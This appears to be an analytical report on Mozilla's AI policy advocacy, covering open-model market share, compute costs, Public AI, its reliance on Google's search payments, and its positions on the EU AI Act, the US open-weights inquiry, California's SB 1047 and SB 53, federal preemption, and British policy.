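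Mozilla's announcement says open models handle "roughly a third of real-world AI usage" and earn only 4% of the revenue. The third is a share of the text processed on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, so it leaves out people who use ChatGPT directly. The 4% comes from a period in 2025 when the open share was about a fifth, so the two figures aren't comparable. Measuring usage by text also raises the open share, because open models do more of the long jobs, such as programming, that consume a lot of text. When OpenRouter counts requests instead, Google alone has 28.7%, and Anthropic and OpenAI together have about another 20%.

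On Hugging Face, Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads by August 2025, and by March 2026 they led by more than 400 million, according to *The ATOM Report* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen family had 942 million downloads by February, about twice as many as Meta's Llama. One company can download the same file many times, so these figures don't measure the number of users. Hugging Face (2026) also finds that about half of all downloads are of models made by individuals or by groups with no clear national base, so ownership is less concentrated than the comparison between the two countries suggests.

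Mozilla attributes the Chinese lead to deliberate industrial policy. By releasing weights, Chinese companies win developers around the world who run the models on their own computers, which partly makes up for American limits on selling chips to China. This gives European businesses more choice, but it also makes them depend on a different small group of companies for new models. Surman wants an alternative to both Silicon Valley and the Chinese laboratories. Baker adds that running a Chinese model on European machines doesn't teach Europeans how its makers built it or how to maintain it. She recommends that anyone who adopts such a model also plan how to stop using it.

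### Chips, cloud and data

Mozilla's critics think it overestimates the importance of the model, because a company can give away a model's weights and still control the chips, data centres, training data and customers. David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker raise this concern in "Open (For Business)", a paper about the concentration of power in AI that *Nature* accepted for publication. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, cites them in an essay and warns that openness is no "silver-bullet solution" to concentrated markets.

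The spending figures support them. IEEE ComSoc's *China's open source AI models to capture a larger share* (2026) reports forecasts that the largest cloud companies, most of them American, would invest about $400 billion in 2025 and more than $520 billion in 2026. Their investment has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and demand for computing power still seems to be growing much faster than supply. The most capable open models need a lot of computing power. NeuronFeed's *Open weight AI models capture majority of production tokens*, a summary of a later edition of Mozilla's report, says that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, needs at least 64 specialised chips across eight machines. Few organisations own that many, so most users of K3 will still rent them.

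Organisations that use K3 through a cloud company will be in a better position than the customers of a closed model, because several cloud companies can offer K3 and compete on price. Smaller models also do many jobs well on hardware that organisations already have. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon have little to fear from free models that run in their data centres, since they earn money whichever model the customer picks.

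Developers of closed models can also regain a lead from independent programmers. In Shrivastava's example, an independent harness (the software around a model) beat a laboratory's own by almost 22 percentage points on a coding test. Within two months the laboratory had fitted its harness more closely to its newest model and overtaken every outside alternative. Baker compares this to Microsoft's habit of building other companies' kinds of product into Windows. No licence on the independent harness could have stopped the laboratory, because it didn't need to copy anything.

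### Public AI

Mozilla's answer to much of this is Public AI, which Nik Marda, Jasmine Sun and Surman set out in a September 2024 paper. The paper predates the first dated evidence of Griffin at Mozilla. The AI Now Institute's essay, which supports the idea, summarises its three parts as public goods (AI components that everyone can use), public participation (a say in what gets built for the people affected) and public benefit (gains that don't all go to a few companies). Marda called it a "public counterpoint" to commercial AI in Tech Brew's *Mozilla wants to start a conversation about who controls AI*, and the paper compares it with public broadcasting and public transport.

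The paper asks governments to fund open AI infrastructure and research, offer financial incentives for public projects, protect workers and enforce antitrust law. One example is an American pilot scheme that gives researchers data and computing power. Microsoft and Nvidia help supply those resources, so this public alternative depends partly on the companies whose power it is supposed to balance.

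Baker, then Mozilla's chairwoman, sat on the steering committee of the AI summit that France held in Paris in February 2025. In Mozilla's *Paris AI Action Summit*, she welcomed the launch of ROOST and of Current AI, which began with $400 million. That sum is useful for datasets and safety tools, but it is less than a thousandth of what the cloud companies were expected to invest in 2026. Baker also counted President Macron's announcement of €109 billion for AI computing as progress, though she didn't say how much of it the public would own or be able to use.

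In November 2025 Mozilla and 44 other organisations, including Mistral, Hugging Face and Wikimedia Europe, wrote to Macron, the German chancellor Friedrich Merz and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. Griffin was leading Mozilla's policy work by then, but the letter lists only organisations as signatories. According to the text in the Open Source Initiative's *Open letter* (2025), they made five requests:

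- change public purchasing rules so that they stop favouring proprietary technology;
- fund the development and upkeep of open-source AI, partly through a new EU Sovereign Tech Fund;
- reserve time on publicly funded computers for open-source and public interest projects;
- make non-sensitive public data easier for open-source developers to obtain;
- help public bodies and businesses learn to use open-source AI.

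These measures would help with the shortage of computing power and data that critics describe. They do not include stronger competition enforcement, which the 2024 paper recommended and which had greatly helped Firefox. Perhaps 45 signatories with different business interests found it easier to agree on public funding.

Governments have since produced more plans than finished systems. The European Commission announced an Open Source Strategy in June 2026, and Carey reports that Canada has committed $890 million to a national AI supercomputer. India is further along with computing. Its government has arranged access to 38,231 AI chips at about 65 rupees an hour, roughly 40% below the market rate. Mozilla's own contributions are any-suite and the Mozilla Data Collective, a marketplace meant to give people who supply training data some control over its use and a share of the proceeds.

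Baker fears that governments will concentrate on licences and neglect everything else that makes open source work. In her July 2026 paper, written for a French research institute, she lists five further things a project needs: sound technology, a committed team, shared decision-making, a product people like, and an organisation that takes responsibility for it. The MySQL database shows why the last one matters. Oracle ended up owning MySQL after the company behind it was sold. The founders distrusted Oracle's plans, so they copied the code and set up a foundation to continue it under the name MariaDB. The licence allowed this, but they also needed people who knew the code. A government that has only downloaded a finished model would have the same right but would lack people with that knowledge.

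### Mozilla's money from Google

Baker does not solve the problem of how to pay for training the largest models for public benefit. Mozilla's own finances show how difficult that could be. Google pays browser makers for sending it searches, and Mozilla says independent browsers need search revenue "to survive". Mozilla therefore campaigns against concentrated power while relying on Google, one of the most powerful technology companies and a seller of closed AI models.

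The conflict came up in the American court case over Google's search business. In March 2025 the Department of Justice filed revised proposals for restoring competition in search, which still included a ban on these payments. Surman replied that a ban would hurt the wrong companies. Independent browsers account for only 1.15% of American searches, so cutting off their income would barely affect Google's dominance. Apple could manage without the money, but Mozilla might have to give up Gecko. That September, Judge Amit Mehta decided not to ban the payments.

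Surman's argument about browsers is reasonable, even though Mozilla had an obvious interest in making it. There is little sign that the payments have softened Mozilla's AI policy, since Mozilla promotes rivals to Google's closed models and supports laws that Google dislikes. Mozilla's dependence on the payments is still a warning for open AI. It has had open code, thousands of volunteers and a well-known product for more than twenty years, but it hasn't found a way to pay for a browser engine without search companies' money. Training a leading AI model costs far more, and its developer has to start on the next one within months.

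## What Mozilla has asked of lawmakers in Europe, the United States and Britain

Mozilla can't match its rivals' spending, so the rules lawmakers set for those rivals matter a lot to it. It has said for years that AI needs binding regulation, but it has also opposed several attempts to regulate AI models. Most of the documents covered here date from 2023 and 2024, before the earliest dated evidence that Griffin worked at Mozilla. Surman signed the most detailed one, and Jenn Taylor Hodges, who has directed Mozilla's US policy work, spoke for Mozilla on others.

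### The EU AI Act's exemption for open source

In the summer of 2023 the European Parliament and the member states were negotiating the final text of the AI Act, and both had drafted special treatment for open source. In *Openness and AI*, Mozilla asked them to reserve this treatment for models under licences that meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, and to list the components a developer must release to qualify. Mozilla worried that large companies would call their models open to escape scrutiny. Open Future's *Mozilla position on Openness & AI in the AI Act* (2023) notes that Mozilla's proposal would exclude a newer family of licences that forbid harmful uses.

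Mozilla also wanted a clear test of when a project becomes commercial. The drafts left it unclear whether a programmer who earned a little money maintaining a free component would count as a business. Mozilla suggested looking at revenue and letting regulators judge difficult cases individually. It said open-source developers should still have duties, but manageable ones.

Mozilla endorsed a paper by GitHub, Hugging Face and others. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* explains that they feared the Act would treat open-source projects as finished commercial products. Mozilla's other main request was for binding duties on the developers of large models. France, Germany and Italy opposed this in November 2023, proposing instead that these developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct, partly to protect young European companies such as Mistral.

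The three governments lost that argument. The Act, which entered into force in August 2024, imposes binding duties on every developer of a general-purpose AI model but exempts open-source developers from some of them. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. A developer who charges for the model loses the exemption. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a developer also loses it if the licence restricts companies with many users, which would appear to rule out Llama 4. Mozilla therefore got the strict view of licences it wanted, but developers can still qualify while keeping their training data private.

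| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for obeying EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | No | No | Yes |

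The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A common way to estimate that number is to multiply the model's parameters, here meaning its weights, by the number of training tokens, and then by six. The factor of six comes from the roughly two calculations per parameter needed to produce a prediction for each token, plus another four to work out how to adjust the weights.

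Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 calculations, which is below the threshold, so its developer can use the exemption. Training one with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the threshold. These are roughly the published figures for two of Meta's Llama 3 models. The developer of the larger model would have to notify the Commission and take on all the duties in the table, unless it could show that the model posed no systemic risk.

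Computing power is a crude measure of danger. The Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which puts its estimated training compute at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, well under the threshold. Yet DeepSeek reported that the model beat the 405-billion-parameter Llama on most tests. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, but only after someone notices the danger.

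### The Code of Practice and the training-data summary

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. For models with systemic risk, signatories promise to decide whether the risks are acceptable before release, and to hold the model back if they aren't. This is demanding for a company that publishes weights, because it can't rely on safeguards that others can remove.

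Unlike Meta, Mozilla welcomed the new duties in *The EU's AI Act at One Year*, a post from August 2025, because they stop large laboratories from leaving all the safety checks to the smaller companies that use their models. Mozilla also published a guide with Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation to help open-source developers work out whether the Act covers them, which duties they have and when they can use the exemption.

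Mozilla was less happy with the Commission's template for the training-data summary, which it thought "falls short of expectations in many respects". The Commission adopted some of the recommendations that Mozilla and Open Future had spent a year making. Under the template, developers name large public datasets and the websites that supplied the most text, which would help a publisher find out whether a developer had used its site. The summary wouldn't help much in finding out why a model keeps repeating a false accusation, because the investigator needs the document itself. It still matters for open-weight models, since their developers can otherwise say very little about their data.

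### Delaying and enforcing the Act

By then European companies were asking the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act. They objected mostly to its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. *AI omnibus* (2026), from the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, said the need to delay those rules was widely acknowledged. *AI Omnibus deal* (2026), from EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, urged lawmakers to reject the resulting compromise because it postponed important protections before they had started to apply.

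Mozilla's position on delaying the Act was vague. Its August 2025 post mentions the calls to "stop the clock" and promises to help make the Act a success, but doesn't say whether Mozilla would accept a postponement. When Axios asked Surman about AI regulation that November for *How Mozilla is adapting to the AI age*, he turned to industrial policy, which he expected to have more effect. Two years earlier, he had put more emphasis on regulation, telling American senators that it was necessary.

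The companies got the delay they wanted when the law amending the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The law moved the deadlines for high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028 and gave the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, a larger role (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

The EU began enforcing the duties Mozilla cared about most, those for general-purpose models, on schedule on 2 August. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was questioning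 OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Its power to restrict access will work much better on companies like these than on developers of open-weight models, whose users may already have copies.

### Washington's inquiry into open weights

President Biden's 2023 executive order told the Commerce Department to find out whether the United States should restrict open-weight models. One of the department's agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), conducted the inquiry. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* lists the restrictions the agency considered, including export controls, licences and bans on publishing certain weights.

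In March 2024 Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, organised a letter to the commerce secretary with nearly 50 signatories. The signatories asked her to judge open models by their marginal risk, and argued that rules on how people use AI would work better than limits on publishing models. They did not want national security agencies to decide the matter alone. *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process* (2024) also calls for public comment before any export controls. Hodges spoke for Mozilla when it announced the letter.

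The agency received 332 comments and reported in July. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) adopts the marginal risk approach and concludes there wasn't enough evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommends that the government monitor warning signs, including how quickly open models catch up with closed ones, and prepare to limit access to weights if the risks grow.

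Mozilla could fairly treat this as a win. But NTIA admits its plan has a weakness, because evidence of a serious danger might appear only after somebody has built or released the model.

Later in 2024 another part of the Commerce Department proposed a milder measure, under which developers of the most advanced models would report on their work to the government. Mozilla objected to this too, replying in October that it took too little account of open-source developers and left them unsure how it would affect them.

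### California's SB 1047

Mozilla's hardest fight was over SB 1047, a California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in early 2024. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers would have had to test these models for "critical harms", such as an attack that killed many people or caused $500 million of damage, and be able to shut down the copies they controlled. The attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules.

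Wiener and the bill's sponsors, who included the youth group Encode Justice, thought the law should hold the developer responsible because it knows the model best, can afford the tests, and can remove a dangerous ability before anyone else has the weights. The largest companies had already promised governments to test their models, and Wiener wanted a law that made them keep that promise. Start-ups objected strongly. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* describes a protest letter written by the investment firm Y Combinator and backed by more than 140 companies.

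Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face wrote to Wiener on 8 August, in a letter reproduced by Mozilla (2024). They praised his plan for CalCompute, a public computing centre, but objected to requiring "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm. They argued that nobody expects the maker of a word processor to guarantee that no criminal will write a ransom note with it. They also feared that the computing threshold would soon apply to start-ups and universities, and wanted the law to require regular updates.

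The comparison with a word processor isn't convincing, because a kidnapper can write the same note by hand and the software adds almost nothing to the crime. The bill as passed excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere, which is close to the marginal risk test that Mozilla had asked Washington to use. The worry about universities also seems overdone, since very few could spend $100 million on training one model.

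The signatories had a better point about modified copies. Under the bill, a developer had to consider what others might do after fine-tuning the model cheaply. The developer of a closed model can limit or refuse fine-tuning. But fine-tuning easily removes most safeguards, so the developer of an open-weight model that could provide dangerous information could hardly have given an honest assurance of safety. Wiener's supporters might reply that such a developer shouldn't publish the weights. In that case the bill would have implicitly restricted some open releases, and Mozilla was right to ask legislators to acknowledge that.

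Legislators softened the bill in August. They replaced "reasonable assurance" with the more familiar legal standard of "reasonable care" and dropped a proposed regulator, though they kept a board that would oversee the thresholds. The bill passed at the end of the month. In its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), Mozilla thanked Wiener for the changes but said the bill would still harm open source and make AI less safe, and asked Governor Gavin Newsom to look for alternatives.

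Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. His main reason, which differed from Mozilla's, was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give people false confidence, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It also protects whistleblowers and revives CalCompute, but doesn't require developers to show that their models are safe. SB 53 is much closer to what Mozilla could accept. Yet Mozilla's *Behind the Manifesto* (2025), a review of its policy work that year, doesn't mention it, though it does mention a Californian privacy law from the same autumn.

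Mozilla has since raised a narrower objection in California, where a law on labelling AI-generated content would make developers revoke the licences of users who don't meet certain obligations. It asked for amendments alongside GitHub, Hugging Face and the image-model company Black Forest Labs. GitHub points out that open-source licences are permanent by design. Programmers could not safely build on a component if its author might have to withdraw permission because of something someone else did. The companies suggested that developers instead tell users about good practice, as the EU's code on transparency allows. This is one of Mozilla's easiest requests to defend, because the law already applies directly to anyone who modifies and deploys a system.

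### The AI Action Plan and the fight over state laws

The Trump administration asked for ideas for an AI Action Plan in early 2025, and Mozilla replied in March. Griffin was by then head of global public policy, but Hodges and her colleague Joel Burke signed the accompanying list of American priorities (Mozilla, 2025). They wanted the government to buy and use more open-source AI, fund the National AI Research Resource (a US pilot scheme that gives researchers computing power), and make the industry disclose its energy use. Mozilla also wrote in its submission that "well-designed regulation is needed", according to MLex's *Mozilla calls for strong federal AI rules, open-source investment* (2025).

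Mozilla opposed export controls on open models. Supporters of the controls fear that China will use American work to catch up. Mozilla answered that more of the world's products would run on American technology if American models were open. The Chinese lead in downloads has since strengthened its argument, because foreign developers who lost access to American weights could use Chinese ones.

The Action Plan, published that July, encouraged open-source and open-weight models and promised researchers better access to computing power. Mozilla had much less success on regulation. In May, House Republicans had added a clause to a large budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing laws aimed specifically at AI, as R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains. Supporters of the clause said that companies could not be expected to follow fifty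 different sets of rules.

Mozilla joined well over a hundred other organisations in writing to Congress against a clause that would have preempted state AI laws. In their letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), they warned that a company could deliberately design a harmful system and face no consequences under state AI law. Congress had passed no comprehensive protections of its own, so the clause would have removed existing rules without replacing them. The signatories included Encode, which had sponsored SB 1047. Mozilla and Encode had disagreed about what California's law should require, but both thought the state should be able to pass one.

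The Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1, according to the Center for American Progress. President Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would set national rules. According to WLF (2026), the blog of a legal foundation that favours free enterprise, any such law is likely to need votes from both parties. A federal law with real duties for large developers would meet Mozilla's old request for national rules, but it might also end the state laws Mozilla defended in 2025.

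### Britain

Mozilla has said much less about AI law in Britain. It seems to have made no formal submission there on AI regulation, and none to the AI Security Institute, which was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. It did send comments to the institute's American counterpart, in Mozilla's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

On 8 November 2023, Moez Draief, then managing director of Mozilla.ai, made Mozilla's usual argument for outside scrutiny to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He accepted the need for testing before release, but warned that only a few companies could afford it if it became too onerous.

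Other witnesses were less sure. Adriano Koshiyama, who runs a company that checks AI systems, described open-source facial recognition software that people were still using even though academics had repeatedly found bias in it and nobody had fixed it. This example is awkward for Mozilla because outsiders found the flaw, as advocates of openness say they will, but that did not lead to a fix. John McDermid, a professor of safety engineering, said he would learn nothing from looking at billions of weights. He also doubted that independent tests would protect large companies, since published crash-test ratings had encouraged carmakers to compete on safety.

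The committee's chair, Tina Stowell, later urged the government not to limit open-source AI, as Computer Weekly's *Conservative peer urges government not to limit open source AI* reports. In January 2025 Camilla de Coverly Veale, the Mozilla Foundation's head of UK policy, asked ministers to cover open source in their planned AI bill. She argued in *Open-source is the secret sauce that will power the future of AI* that if the law settled questions such as liability only for closed models, businesses would choose those models for the legal certainty. Ministers had still not introduced a bill that November, when Surman hosted a breakfast in Parliament to discuss AI for the public good.

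### Whether the positions fit together

*AI Insight Forum* (Surman, 2023), a submission to the US Senate also dated 8 November 2023, gives the fullest account of what Mozilla wants from regulation. Surman used the example of a company that adapts a laboratory's model into a mental health chatbot, which then gives harmful advice. The company chose to use the model for that purpose, but the model's tendency to invent facts may come from its original training, and the laboratory is usually better placed to fix it. He therefore wanted lawmakers to divide liability among everyone involved, with lighter treatment for a small non-profit than for a large company that releases models as a business strategy. He again opposed licensing.

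He also told senators to be sceptical of anyone who wanted to regulate only the uses of AI. Four months later, Mozilla's joint letter to the Commerce Department asked for more focus on uses and less on models. The two positions can be reconciled, since his advice concerned who should pay for harm and the letter concerned whether the government should stop people from publishing weights. But it seems unclear which issue Mozilla thought more important.

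Mozilla's positions on how to define open source are harder to explain. In Brussels, where it feared that large companies would abuse an exemption, it wanted a strict definition that excluded licences with restrictions on use. In California a year later, where it feared that a law would burden open developers, it and its two co-signatories asked Wiener for a broader definition that covered models released with "some legal or technical limitations". Perhaps Mozilla compromised to get a joint letter, because Hugging Face hosts many models with restrictive licences.

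On most other points Mozilla has been fairly consistent. It accepts rules that make large developers disclose information, test their models and report problems. It opposes licences, bans on publication and demands that developers guarantee what strangers will do with their models. It could therefore support the EU's AI Act and still oppose SB 1047, even though the Act has a lower threshold.

Mozilla's case for openness is harder to make for models that are too dangerous to publish. Neither Surman's submission nor the letter to Wiener names an ability that would justify keeping weights private. But in March 2025 Mozilla asked the Trump administration to take NTIA's position on export controls, and NTIA had allowed for restrictions if the evidence changed. One of the dangers in NTIA's definition of a dual-use model is that it could help with powerful cyberattacks by finding security flaws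 automatically, an ability that the British tests of OpenAI's Astra models measured in 2026. If a developer that had signed the EU's Code of Practice wanted to publish the weights of a model that good at hacking, it would first have to show that the risk was acceptable. Mozilla has helped developers follow that code, so it would find it hard to object if the risk was judged unacceptable.
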